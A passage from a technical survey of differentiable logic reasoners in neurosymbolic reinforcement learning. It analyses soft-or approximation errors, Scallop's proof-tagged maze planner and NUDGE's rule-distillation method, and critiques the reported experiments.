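With γ = 0.01, which Shindo and colleagues used in all their experiments, the error is small here. With γ = 0.1, a conclusion that does not follow in crisp logic can score above one half. The safe range for γ also depends on the size of the problem. Combining 15,120 false ground instances gives a value of 0.096 at γ = 0.01 and 0.96 at γ = 0.1, before the program combines any slots or steps.

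The drift affects an agent's choice of action less than one might expect from these numbers. NUDGE converts the values of its actions into probabilities with a softmax, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every value. The drift therefore affects the choice only when it differs between actions, as when one action has many rules that are one atom short and another has none. But it does make the valuation harder to inspect directly, because a reader who doesn't know S, M, T and γ cannot tell whether a value of 0.07 means weak evidence or none.

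### Values above 1

The same bound applies to true atoms. If n ground instances all have the value 1, soft-or returns 1 + γ ln n, which is outside the range of a truth value. Shindo and colleagues correct this by dividing all of soft-or's results by the largest one whenever it exceeds 1. αILP does the same. According to the appendices on NUDGE and H2RL, values lie between 0 and 1, but the soft-or printed there omits the division, so the equations as written do not guarantee that range.

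Dividing also lowers the values of some observed facts. In the worked example that Shindo and colleagues give, the always-true atom supports itself, so it exceeds 1 whenever soft-or combines it with a copy of itself. The merge with the old valuation then divides every atom's value by 1 + γ ln 2. An observed fact that no rule derives gains nothing from the merge, so it loses 0.7% of its value per step at γ = 0.01 and 6.5% at γ = 0.1. After three steps, a fact that started at 1 has a value of 0.98 at the lower γ and 0.82 at the higher.

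Omitting the division causes a different distortion. The program pads short rule bodies with the always-true atom, whose value rises to 1 + γ ln(SM + 1) after one step. From the second step onwards, the padding therefore multiplies a short rule's value by more than 1. With six ground instances, five slots and γ = 0.01, three padding atoms raise a rule's value by about 11%. The printed rules do not show the padding, so a reader would have no reason to expect this advantage.

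### True conclusions lose strength

Rule weights cause the opposite error. If an enemy is certainly close, all three body atoms of NUDGE's jump rule are 1, so crisp logic would treat the conclusion as certain, but its weighted value is only about 0.574. The rest of the weight in that slot is on other candidate rules, which contribute almost nothing to jumping. If a second rule with the same weight used this conclusion in its body, its own conclusion would get only 0.574 × 0.574 ≈ 0.33, although crisp logic would treat that as certain too.

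Running more steps does not recover the lost value. In ∂ILP, a second derivation from the same evidence would raise a value of 0.574 to 0.819, but soft-or with γ = 0.01 raises it only to 0.581. For the same reason, the value changes little if several slots choose the same rule.

The row of four cells from the earlier sections shows both errors together. Suppose each of the two reachability rules has one slot, which puts a weight of 0.9 on that rule and 0.1 on a rule that derives nothing. With γ = 0.01 and no division, the values are as follows.

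| Atom | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | ∂ILP, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reachable(a,b) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| reachable(a,c) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.979 |
| reachable(a,d) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.729 |
| reachable(d,a) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

Soft-or almost removes the inflation that made ∂ILP's values depend on the number of steps, but the false atom reachable(d,a) no longer stays at exactly 0. Both systems give the longest derivation about 0.73 because they multiply by a weight of 0.9 three times.

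Uncertain observations lower the values further, especially for long rules. Adding a true condition that the vision system scores at 0.9 lowers the value of a rule's conclusion by a tenth, although it would change nothing in crisp logic. So when two actions compete, the one with the shorter rule has an advantage that doesn't show in the printed weights.

### When the result is exact

The reasoner reproduces crisp forward chaining in the limit as γ approaches 0 with T fixed, provided that every starting value is 0 or 1 and every slot puts its whole weight on one rule. Multiplication then agrees with "and", soft-or agrees with "or", and the weighted average selects a single rule, so each step applies the consequence operator cn once, using the selected rules. After T steps, the atoms with value 1 are those the rules can derive within T rounds, which include every entailed atom only if T is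 large enough to reach the fixed point.

There is one exception to the match with ordinary logic. To save memory, Shindo and colleagues do not let two variables in a rule body stand for the same object. One of their image rules requires two objects that are close to each other:

```
kp(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X), closeby(O1,O2).
```

In ordinary logic, O1 and O2 could be the same object, so an image with a single object would satisfy the rule if an object counts as close to itself. The reasoner instead requires two different objects. Whoever wrote the rule presumably meant this, but the requirement isn't in the printed text.

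In practice γ is never 0, so it is useful to know how small it has to be. Assume that the first two conditions hold, and let δ = γ ln(SM + 1) and L be the largest number of atoms in a body. Without the division, true conclusions never fall below 1. After one step, false atoms are at most δ and true atoms at most 1 + δ. In the second step, every body that could support a false conclusion contains at least one false atom, so the conclusion is at most

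δ + δ(1 + δ)^(L−1)

With six ground instances, five slots and bodies of up to four atoms, this bound is 0.07 at γ = 0.01, so treating every value above 0.5 as true would recover the crisp result exactly. At γ = 0.1 the bound is 1.18, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The condition on the weights is harder to meet. A softmax never gives a rule a weight of exactly 1, but it can come extremely close. *Source code for src.eval_clause_infer*, a file from αILP's published code, includes a function that assigns each slot a raw score of 100 for its own rule and 0 for the others. A softmax over ten such scores gives the chosen rule a weight that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The code's documentation, *src package*, lists defaults of three slots, three steps and γ = 0.01, so a system with such weights would closely approximate crisp logic on small problems.

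Shindo and colleagues also tested the reasoner near this limit, supplying the correct rules and setting the weights to select them. The reasoner had to decide whether images of coloured shapes followed a pattern, such as "two pairs of objects with the same shape". Its test accuracy was 100% on four patterns and about 95% on the other two. ResNet50, a standard image network, scored between 51% and 57%, close to guessing, but it had to learn the patterns from examples, so the comparison provides little evidence about learning. The reasoner's accuracy does show that soft inference can work with an imperfect vision system when the rules are right and the weights are nearly crisp.

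When αILP later learned the weights from labelled images, one rule got nearly all the weight. In agents that learn from reward, the weights have been less concentrated on one rule. Delfosse and colleagues print rules for NUDGE in three games, with weights from 0.268 to 0.995.

### Choosing a smooth "or"

Shindo and colleagues avoided the maximum because its repeated use can interrupt the flow of gradients. Soft-or is one of several possible replacements. The table compares four functions for two derivations that each have the value 0.6. The slope determines how much training can adjust the rules behind an input.

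| Function | Formula | Result for (0.6, 0.6) | Slope for each input | Result for (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(x, y) | 0.6 | undefined at a tie | 0 |
| Probabilistic sum | x + y − xy | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bounded sum | min(1, x + y) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-or, γ = 0.01 | γ ln(exp(x/γ) + exp(y/γ)) | 0.607 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Soft-or, γ = 0.1 | the same | 0.669 | 0.5 | 0.069 |

The bounded sum fails here because the inputs add up to more than 1, which puts the result at its ceiling. A small change in either input then has no effect, so neither derivation can improve. Below the ceiling, the slope for each input is 1. The probabilistic sum gives every input a nonzero slope as long as the others are below 1, but it inflates repeated derivations, as in ∂ILP.

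For soft-or, the slope of input i is

exp(xᵢ/γ) / ( exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ) )

These slopes are positive and sum to 1, so they divide a fixed amount of gradient among the inputs, with larger inputs getting more. How evenly they divide it depends on γ. If the inputs are 0.6 and 0.5, the weaker one gets 27% of the gradient at γ = 0.1 but only 0.005% at γ = 0.01. At the setting that Shindo and colleagues chose, soft-or therefore behaves almost like the maximum they wanted to avoid, unless the inputs are within a few hundredths of each other. This may do little harm early in training, because random initial weights tend to give the slots similar values, so several of them still receive a gradient. Later, if one rule supports an atom noticeably less than another does, the weaker rule gets almost no gradient to strengthen it.

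It is an open question whether this harms learning. Evans and Grefenstette compared the maximum and the probabilistic sum by training with both. Shindo and colleagues instead plotted how far soft-or and the probabilistic sum lie from the logical "or". Soft-or with a small γ is closer than the probabilistic sum, which supports using it for inference, but the plots do not show how well either function trains.

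### Why the values are not probabilities

Shindo and colleagues describe the entries of the valuation as probabilities, and Delfosse and colleagues use the term "probabilistic atoms". Some inputs may be probabilities, since a vision system can output the probability that an object is red. The results of inference generally are not probabilities, because the arithmetic ignores how the atoms depend on one another.

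Multiplying two probabilities gives the probability of both events only if the events are independent. Suppose the vision system gives an object a 0.5 chance of being red and a 0.5 chance of being blue. A rule body that requires the object to be both gets the value 0.25, although the true probability is 0. If a body contains two atoms that are always true together, each with a probability of 0.9, their product is 0.81, but the correct probability is 0.9.

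"Or" has the same problem. If two events each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that at least one happens can be anything from 0.6 to 1. It is 0.6 if they always happen together, 0.84 if they are independent, and 1 if one happens whenever the other does not. No function of the two probabilities alone can be right in all three cases. Soft-or gives about 0.607 in each, which is nearly right for two derivations that rest on the same evidence and too low for independent ones.

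A subtler problem is that the reasoner counts a rule's weight every time a derivation uses the rule. Delfosse and colleagues interpret a weight as the probability that a given rule fills a given slot. In the four-cell example, each of the two reachability rules would then belong to the program with probability 0.9. Deriving reachable(a,d) requires both rules, and if the slots are independent, the probability that both are present is 0.81. The reasoner gives 0.73 because the derivation uses the recursive rule twice and the reasoner multiplies by its weight each time. A correct calculation would count that rule's probability once, since a rule that is in the program for the first step is also in it for the second.

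A value of 0.73 therefore does not mean that the conclusion would be true in 73% of similar situations. The values can still rank conclusions usefully, and an agent needs little more than a ranking to act well. But before setting a safety threshold such as "ask for help below 0.8", a person overseeing the agent should measure how often conclusions at each value turn out to be true.

### Does easier learning make rules less interpretable?

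Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, argue that smoothing logic so that it can be trained involves a general tradeoff: "the more learnable, the less interpretable". Their evidence comes mainly from decision trees that controlled the heating and cooling of a simulated house, where electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 6 pm. An ordinary decision tree applies a yes-or-no test at each split. Theirs compared a weighted mixture of four inputs with a threshold, then used a sigmoid to send the decision partly down both branches.

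Trees that began as a copy of a hand-written rule usually stayed close enough to a set of yes-or-no questions to be rounded to one, but trees that began with random weights did not end up close to any. The hand-written rule had the lowest costs overall, so the hard-to-read trees did not learn especially well either. Graf and Emami attribute this to sigmoids so steep they are almost steps, which work badly with gradients estimated from samples. The experiment does not show that smoother trees would have learned better.

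Two other experiments in the same paper, both using logical neural networks, go against the general claim. Each unit in these networks acts as an "and" or "or" gate with trainable weights on its inputs. In one experiment, the network had to control the cooling in a simple simulation. Graf and Emami started with a very smooth sigmoid and made it steeper after each episode. The network learned to turn the cooling on when it was hot and power was cheap, and it gave zero weight to two decoy inputs with random truth values. The final weights were all 0 or 1, and the policy was optimal. This shows that a system trained with smooth logic can end up with crisp rules, although the problem was tiny, its best solution was a crisp rule, and training could follow gradients through the simulation itself, which is rarely possible.

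The log-sum-exp reasoner has two separate sources of smoothness, and the claim applies differently to each. A larger γ spreads the gradient over more derivations but also lifts false atoms further above zero, so there is a real trade-off during training. The printed rules stay just as short, and their symbols keep the same meaning. However, a larger γ reduces fidelity, because the rules determine the agent's conclusions less exactly. Since γ is set rather than learned, developers could lower it gradually, as Graf and Emami did with their sigmoid, and check whether the agent still chooses the same actions.

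The rule weights are harder to sharpen. The slope of a softmax weight w with respect to its own raw score is w(1 − w), which is 0.24 at a weight of 0.574 but 0.01 at 0.99, so training slows as a slot approaches a definite choice. Developers could round the weights afterwards, but Graf and Emami warn that the nearest crisp solution is not in general a good one.

Rounding can also delete information that an agent's policy uses. In GetOut, NUDGE's rule for jumping away from an enemy has a weight of 0.574, and its rule for going right to fetch the key has a weight of 0.291. When an enemy is close and the key is to the right, both rule bodies are true, and the weights make jumping more probable. If both weights became 1, the rules would tie. A crisp version would need another way to express the priority, such as an ordered list in which the agent goes for the key only if no enemy is near.

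## Scallop's maze agent: a policy that needs many rounds of inference

Jiang and Luo's stacking policy takes three inference steps to derive a move, and the action rules of most later agents, such as NUDGE, take only one. But an agent that plans a route has to keep applying its rules until the route reaches the goal. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes such an agent for a simplified Pac-Man maze. The agent is written in a programming language, also called Scallop, that connects neural networks to recursive logic rules.

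### The game and its rules

The maze is a 5 × 5 grid with the player, a goal and up to five enemies in random positions. At each step the agent receives an image of the maze and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and touching an enemy ends the game with no reward.

A neural network takes one cell of the image at a time and outputs the probabilities that it contains the player, the goal or an enemy. These become the starting values of the atoms for actor, goal and enemy. Scallop then applies rules that Li and colleagues wrote by hand. With one symbol for each cell in place of two coordinates, they amount to this:

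```
safe(C)     :- cell(C), not enemy(C).
edge(C,D,A) :- safe(C), safe(D), leads(A,C,D).
next(D,A)   :- actor(C), edge(C,D,A).
path(D,D)   :- next(D,A).
path(D,F)   :- path(D,E), edge(E,F,A).
action(A)   :- next(D,A), path(D,G), goal(G).
```

The atom leads(A,C,D) means that action A takes the player from cell C to the neighbouring cell D. The last rule supports an action if it moves the player to a cell from which a chain of safe cells leads to the goal.

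The recursive rule for path adds one cell per round, so reaching a goal n moves away requires n − 1 rounds. Opposite corners are eight moves apart, so a path between them takes seven rounds, or more if it detours around enemies. αILP runs three steps by default. Even if all three applied this rule, the agent would find no route to a goal more than four moves away. Scallop normally repeats the rules until nothing changes, with no number of rounds fixed in advance.

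Scallop finishes deriving a predicate before negating it, so that the "not" in the first rule cannot let a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion. It rejects programs in which no such order exists. Here the enemy atoms come directly from the network, so they are complete before the first rule runs.

### Tags

Scallop attaches a tag to every fact (its term for a ground atom). The programmer chooses an algebra, which defines how "and", "or" and "not" act on tags and when a tag counts as unchanged. If the tags are true and false, the result is ordinary forward chaining. In the simplest probabilistic algebra, tags are numbers between 0 and 1, "and" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" subtracts from 1.

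Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 3 × 3 maze with columns A to C and rows 1 to 3. The player is in C1 and the goal is C3. The network gives C2 a 0.9 chance of containing an enemy, B2 a 0.8 chance, and every other cell a 0.1 chance. The table shows the best route found so far. Its last column shows the values that would result from multiplying instead of taking the minimum.

| Round | Best route so far | Minimum | Product |
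|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | straight through C2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 4 | around C2, through B2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 6 | around both, through column A | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 7 | no change, so inference stops | 0.9 | 0.53 |

Ordinary forward chaining would stop after four rounds, because by then it has connected every pair of cells. The tags keep improving for two more rounds, and the safe route appears only after those rounds.

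### Two routes through one cell

*Scallop* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the system, uses proofs as tags because a single number cannot record which facts a conclusion depends on. A proof is a minimal set of input facts from which the rules can derive the conclusion. For "and", Scallop combines a proof of each part into one set. For "or", it keeps the proofs as separate alternatives. It computes a probability only at the end, when it can account for facts that the proofs share.

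Suppose two routes lead to the goal, one through cells A and C and the other through cells B and C. The network gives A and B a 0.9 chance of being safe and C a 0.5 chance. If the cells are independent, each route is safe with probability 0.45, and the chance that at least one is safe is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.495. If each route had its own cell with a 0.5 chance of being safe instead of sharing C, that chance would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.698. The table compares several ways of merging the routes.

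| Method | Shared risky cell | Separate risky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.495 | 0.698 |
| Probabilistic sum | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| Bounded sum | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Soft-or, γ = 0.01 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| Soft-or, γ = 0.1 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Minimum and maximum | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Proofs, best one kept | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Proofs, both kept | 0.495 | 0.698 |

The probabilistic sum counts C twice, as if the second route gave the agent another chance of getting past it. This could lead the agent to choose a worse move. Another move with a single route that had a 0.6 chance of being safe would be better, but the probabilistic sum would rank it lower. Soft-or with a small γ again undervalues independent routes. With both proofs, {A, C} and {B, C}, Scallop can add the two probabilities and subtract the chance that A, B and C are all safe, which gives 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.405 = 0.495.

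With proofs, a rule's weight also counts only once. Scallop treats the weight as another input fact, and a fact can appear only once in a proof. In the row of four cells, Scallop would therefore give reachable(a,d) the correct value of 0.81, whereas the log-sum-exp reasoner gives 0.73.

The number of proofs can grow exponentially with the number of input facts, and no one knows an efficient general method for computing an exact probability from them. Scallop therefore keeps only the k most likely proofs at each step. On one question about the contents of a photograph, Huang and colleagues' system generated 2,619 proofs and took 14 minutes. With k = 3, it generated 39 proofs and took half a second. The error in the final probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of the discarded proofs.

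Tasks differ in how many proofs they need. In a test of adding four handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues measured 47% accuracy with k = 1 and 95% with k = 3. The maze agent uses k = 1, so the value of an action is based on its single best route. That suits an agent that can follow only one route at a time.

### What the agent learned and what people wrote

Li and colleagues trained the agent by Q-learning, which estimates the expected return of each action in each state and corrects the estimates using the rewards that follow. In this agent, the estimates are the values of the four action atoms. Scallop can differentiate these values with respect to the network's outputs, so the network learns to classify cells from errors in the estimates, without anyone labeling the cells.

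The comparison agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network trained to estimate the same four values directly from the whole image. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test games in which the player reached the goal within a set limit.

| Agent | Training episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network with hand-written planner | 50 | 99.4% |
| Deep Q-network | 50,000 | 84.9% |

The first agent learned only to recognize what each cell contains. People wrote the rules for how each action moves the player, for avoiding enemies, and for finding a route. They also added rules that penalize the network during training if it finds more than one player, more than one goal or more than five enemies. The deep Q-network had to learn all of this from rewards, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their program contains game rules that this baseline lacked. The thousandfold difference in training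 therefore mostly shows how useful a correct planner is, and doesn't show that an agent can learn one quickly.

Reading the image one cell at a time probably helped too. The network applies the same weights to all 25 cells, and an episode lasts at most 30 moves, so 50 episodes can provide up to 37,500 images of single cells. A comparison with a baseline that also read the maze cell by cell, but had to learn its own planner, would have shown how much the rules helped beyond this.

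Li and colleagues argue that the recursive rules let the trained agent handle larger mazes. This is plausible because the rules for path don't depend on the size of the grid, but their experiment used only the 5 × 5 maze.

### What a proof offers an inspector

Unlike a rule's weight, which is the same in every state, a proof identifies the observations behind a particular decision. *Debugging Proofs*, a page in the Scallop language's documentation, explains how to get such proofs. The programmer numbers the input facts, and Scallop returns the proofs of each conclusion as lists of those numbers, marking whether each fact had to be true or false.

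The documentation's example adds two digits. The first is a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 2 with probability 0.9, and the second has the reverse probabilities. For a sum of 3, Scallop returns two proofs, "1 and 2" and "2 and 1", and a probability of 0.8119. The exact answer is 0.82, because the two proofs cannot both hold. Scallop's answer differs because the example treats the readings of a digit as independent, although a digit cannot be both a 1 and a 2. Scallop can rule out such combinations if the programmer declares the readings mutually exclusive, but a reader would not learn from the proofs alone that this declaration is missing.

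For a move in the maze, the proof would list the player's cell, the goal's cell, and every cell on the chosen route as free of enemies. If the move is bad, a person can compare this list with the image. Any wrong entry is a fault in perception, and if there are none, the fault lies in the planner. Li and colleagues checked the networks' outputs by hand in this way across their tasks and found that most errors came from perception. In a task about family relationships, for example, the language model RoBERTa extracted only 84.69% of the relationships correctly. They report no experiment on whether other people can use proofs to find faults.

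The record lists input facts but not the rules that connect them, and with k = 1 it gives only one route per action. To find out why the agent went up rather than right, a person has to compare the proofs for both moves. A proof also doesn't explain why the network mistook an empty cell for an enemy.

Someone who read only the rules could not predict how the agent weighs a route's length against the risk of meeting an enemy. To make the agent prefer short routes, Li and colleagues gave every cell a probability of 0.99, so a route's value falls by about 1% for each cell it uses. The full program mentions this only in a comment. With this penalty, the agent prefers a detour that is two cells longer as soon as the network gives one cell on the short route more than about a 2% chance of containing an enemy (assuming it is certain about the rest).

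No predicate represents time, so the agent plans as if the enemies will stay where they are. A reader can also see this from the rules without watching the agent play. It could be a serious fault in a game with moving enemies, and it may not be easy to repair. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) say in *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop*, a longer guide to the language, that Scallop's syntax makes it difficult to write programs that require planning.

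### Faster inference and language models

The original Scallop runs its rules on CPUs, while the neural networks around it run on graphics chips (GPUs). In *Lobster*, Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues (2025) moved the rules to GPUs as well and report an average speedup of 5.3 times over eight applications. The gain was smaller on Pathfinder, where training took 32 hours instead of 41. Pathfinder uses rules much like the maze agent's to decide whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image. When training networks, Lobster tracks one proof per fact, which Biberstein and colleagues found sufficient for many programs.

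Exact inference remains harder to speed up. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) describes a GPU system that computes exact probabilities and gradients. The system matched Scallop's accuracy at adding handwritten digits, but its exact inference was slower than that of ProbLog2, an established probabilistic logic system. *DPNL* (2026) avoids building the complete record of derivations where it can. This could save a lot of work but might also leave an inspector with less to examine.

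Differentiable planning has also been used for more than choosing the next step in a maze. Dylan, a planner from *Learning from Less* (2025), gives a reinforcement-learning agent extra rewards for completing subtasks and can also combine simple policies into new behaviours.

In the published examples that combine Scallop with a language model, the system answers questions and does not choose actions. The task in one example is to find the date ten days ago, given that Jane finished her PhD on January 5, 2008, and that today is the tenth anniversary. GPT-4 extracts the dates and the relations between them, and Scallop's rules calculate the answer, December 26, 2017. A person can check each extracted fact separately from the arithmetic.

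GPT-4 does not learn from the rules in this example. Li and colleagues did train RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, through Scallop's rules in the family-relationship task. They write in their 2024 guide that how to pass a learning signal back from the rules to a large language model "remains an open question".

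## NUDGE: rules distilled from a neural agent

Writing rules by hand, as for the maze agent, requires someone who already knows how to play. Generating them from templates avoids this but produces too many candidates when a game has several kinds of object. In NUDGE ("Neurally Guided Differentiable Logic Policies"), Delfosse and colleagues use a neural network that already plays the game well to decide which candidate rules to keep, then train the weights of those rules from reward.

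The network is used only to propose rules and has no part in choosing the finished agent's actions, so the rules are the agent's own policy, not a separate explanation of a black box. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about the network. Training on reward adjusts the rules' weights after the search, and Delfosse and colleagues do not report how often the finished agent and the network would choose the same action.

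### Finding candidate rules

NUDGE starts from an object-centric state, a list of the objects in the game with properties such as type and position. All the agents in the experiments received this list ready-made, so the results give little evidence of how well NUDGE would work with an unreliable vision system. The predicate functions work from this list. For instance, the one for closeby converts the distance between two objects into a value between 0 and 1. In *NUDGE*, the guide to the released code, the GitHub user k4ntz describes each predicate function as a simple Python function, which a person has to write for every new game.

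The search begins with elementary rules that mention only the types of the objects:

```
jump(agent) :- type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy).
```

NUDGE extends each rule by one atom, trying atoms built from a list of permitted predicates. In GetOut, the game with a key, a door and an enemy, the list contains type, closeby, on_left, on_right, have_key and not_have_key. NUDGE then uses beam search: it scores the extended rules, keeps a fixed number of the best, and extends those in turn.

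To score a rule R, NUDGE imagines an agent that has no other rule and compares it with the neural agent in a set of recorded states:

score(R) = ( Σₛ Σₐ π_neural(a|s) · π_R(a|s) ) / N(R)

The inner sum is large when both agents favour the same action. N(R) adds up how strongly the rule's body holds over all states and all ground instances of the rule. Delfosse and colleagues divide by N(R) because a short rule applies almost everywhere and would otherwise score too high.

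The formula, as printed, appears to overcorrect. Suppose there are four actions and 1,000 recorded states, and the neural agent is certain to jump in 400 of them and never jumps in the rest. Under NUDGE's softmax, a rule that certainly applies gives its action a probability of e / (e + 3) = 0.475 and each other action 0.175. If the rule does not apply, each action gets 0.25.

| Rule for jumping | States where it applies | Neural agent jumps in | Sum | Score |
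|---|---|---|---|---|
| If there is an enemy | 1,000 | 400 of these | 295 | 0.30 |
| If an enemy is close | 400 | all of these | 340 | 0.85 |
| A rare, wrong condition | 10 | none of these | 249 | 24.9 |

The good rule scores higher than the short one, as intended, but the wrong rule scores far higher than both. Each state where a rule doesn't apply still adds 0.25 to the sum, whatever the neural agent does there, while N counts only the states where the rule applies. Averaging over those states alone would give 0.30, 0.48 and 0.18, a sensible order. NUDGE's rules for GetOut are reasonable, so the program may compute the score differently from the paper. k4ntz puts the instructions for the beam search under a heading marked "TODO", and the example command for 3Fishes, another of the games, runs the search without scoring.

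Experiments suggest that guidance helps. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents on rules the search had generated but not filtered: 5 for GetOut, 30 for 3Fishes and 40 for a game called Loot. With the strictest filter, NUDGE had 5, 6 and 8 rules, respectively. The agents with unfiltered rules did worse than NUDGE in all three games, and worse than a neural agent trained with PPO. Both versions had five rules in GetOut, so NUDGE's advantage there must have come from having better rules rather than fewer.

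### Training the weights

NUDGE spreads the weight of each of its slots over the candidates with the softmax described earlier. The slots start with random weights, and an actor-critic method with a neural critic trains them. After every action, NUDGE computes how much better things went than the critic expected:

δ = r + d · V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate, s′ is the next state and d = 0.99 is the discount on later rewards. It then shifts the rule weights W in the direction δ · ∇ log π(a|s). If the agent jumped and δ is positive, the rules that supported jumping gain weight in their slots at the expense of other candidates. The experiments used PPO, which also limits how far a single update can change the policy.

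In GetOut, training made the weights more concentrated, and about half of the ten candidates ended up with low weights because they were redundant. But the policy did not settle firmly on the others. The five printed weights (0.574, 0.562, 0.315, 0.296 and 0.291) add up to 2.04. Each of the five slots has a total weight of 1, so if each printed weight comes from a different slot, the list accounts for about 41% of the total. A reader cannot tell whether the remainder lies on other candidates or on the same rules through other slots. This may not matter much, because soft-or mostly follows the largest input. NUDGE can also prune low-weight rules after training, but Delfosse and colleagues do not report whether pruning changes the returns.

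### From rule values to actions

NUDGE's action rules have only state atoms in their bodies (observations such as closeby or have_key), so a single inference step derives every action they support. This makes the policy much easier to read than Jiang and Luo's stacking program, because a person can read each rule separately instead of tracing a chain of invented predicates. This restriction also limits what the rules can express. The maze agent works out whether a safe route exists by applying a rule repeatedly. For NUDGE, a person would need to write a predicate function that finds the route, and that part of the reasoning would be missing from the printed policy.

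An action can have several rules, each for a different reason. In GetOut, the agent may go right to fetch the key or to reach the door. NUDGE therefore gives the two rules separate heads, right(1) and right(2), and combines their values with soft-or before applying the softmax.

The softmax makes the agent indecisive. Even if the rules derive one of four actions with certainty and give the others a value of 0, that action gets a probability of only 0.475, as in the scoring example. Jiang and Luo's decoder would give it a probability of 1. With NUDGE's trained weight of 0.574 for jumping, the softmax probability falls to 0.37. If the enemy is close and the key is to the right, the result is as follows.

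| Action | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.574 | 0.35 |
| Right | 0.291 | 0.26 |
| Left | 0 | 0.20 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0.20 |

No rule supports going left or standing still, yet the agent would do one or the other about 39% of the time.

The agents in the experiments probably did not behave like this. A diagram in the paper shows a state where the largest value is 0.89 for going right and 0.32 for jumping. A plain softmax would give these actions probabilities of 0.42 and 0.24, but the diagram shows 0.95 and 0.05. Multiplying the values by a constant before the softmax cannot reproduce all four of the diagram's probabilities, so they may be only illustrative. The score in Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, is better evidence. The chicken can go up, go down or wait. A plain softmax would send it up at most 58% of the time and down at least 21%,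 so its net speed would be about a third of the maximum. An agent that slow could hardly reach the reported score of 21.4 when a deep Q-network scored 25.8.

Neither the paper nor k4ntz's guide mentions rescaling the values before the softmax. Another possible explanation is that the agent explores with an ε-greedy strategy, as described in the paper's appendix. This normally means taking the highest-ranked action except for a small share of random ones, and that share falls to 2% after nearly 2,000 episodes. Elsewhere, however, Delfosse and colleagues write that they sample actions from the policy.

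The difference matters for predicting the agent. In the state above, a greedy agent jumps almost every time, while one that samples from a plain softmax jumps about one time in three, even though both have the same printed rules and weights.

### Returns with and without the weights

Delfosse and colleagues built GetOut and two other games that require some reasoning about objects. In 3Fishes, the agent is a fish that has to eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. In Loot, the agent collects keys and opens chests of the matching colour. The table gives average returns, including those of agents that used NUDGE's rules with every weight fixed at 1.

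| Game | Random actions | All weights 1 | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut | −22.5 | 11.59 | 17.86 |
| 3Fishes | −0.73 | −0.24 | 0.05 |
| Loot | 0.57 | 0.51 | 5.66 |

Delfosse and colleagues report that NUDGE scored higher than the neural PPO agent in 3Fishes, varied less between runs in GetOut and learned faster in Loot, where PPO trained for 5 million steps and NUDGE for 800,000. The three games were designed to suit an agent that reasons about objects, and people had supplied the relevant concepts, such as being bigger or having the key.

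An expert supplied the rules for two Atari games and NUDGE learned only their weights, so these games were a weaker test of rule learning. NUDGE scored 21.4 in Freeway. In Asterix, where the player collects some objects and avoids others, it scored 6,259, against 124.5 for a deep Q-network. Random play scored 235, so the network's score cannot be that of a successfully trained agent. Delfosse and colleagues took that score from a 2016 paper and did not train a network on the same lists of objects that NUDGE used.

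The middle column of the table shows how well the rules perform without their weights. In Loot, the return falls to the level of random play. In GetOut, the unweighted rules keep most of the improvement over random play, and in 3Fishes, the returns with and without weights differ by only about one standard deviation.

The trained weights for Loot suggest why. The rules for going to a chest apply only if the agent has its key, and their weights lie between 0.732 and 0.995, compared with 0.268 to 0.508 for the rules for going to a key. As with jumping and fetching the key in GetOut, the weights set a priority. If the agent holds the key to a chest on its left while another key lies to its right, the weights favour opening the chest first. With all weights at 1, the two directions tie, and the agent may go back and forth between them.

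A second possible explanation is that the unweighted agents included rules that training had almost switched off. They reused NUDGE's "set of action rules", a term that elsewhere in the paper covers all the candidates. If it does here too, setting every weight to 1 switched the bad candidates back on, and the comparison measures the benefit of selecting rules as well as ranking them. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that weighted, differentiable rules are superior to unweighted ones. An ordered list, with the chest rules ahead of the key rules, would have been a stronger baseline.

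### Repair by swapping a predicate

Delfosse and colleagues also tested the trained agents on changed versions of the games without retraining them. GetOut+ has a larger world and five enemies. Loot-C changes the colours of the chests. In 3Fishes-C all the fish are the same size, and the agent, which is green, has to eat the green fish and avoid the red one. These are the returns in the version of the paper Delfosse and colleagues posted online; the conference version has 3.6 for NUDGE in 3Fishes-C.

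| Changed game | Random actions | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut+ | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot-C | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| 3Fishes-C | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |

PPO did barely better than random play in all three. The new colours in Loot-C did not affect NUDGE, but it lost most of its return in GetOut+, which is much harder. A fourth game, Loot-hard, adds an exit that the agent must reach after opening the chests. Both agents seem to have trained on that game, and their scores were close. NUDGE averaged 9.2 and PPO 8.4, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 3.2. So PPO could learn this type of game but failed to transfer what it had learned.

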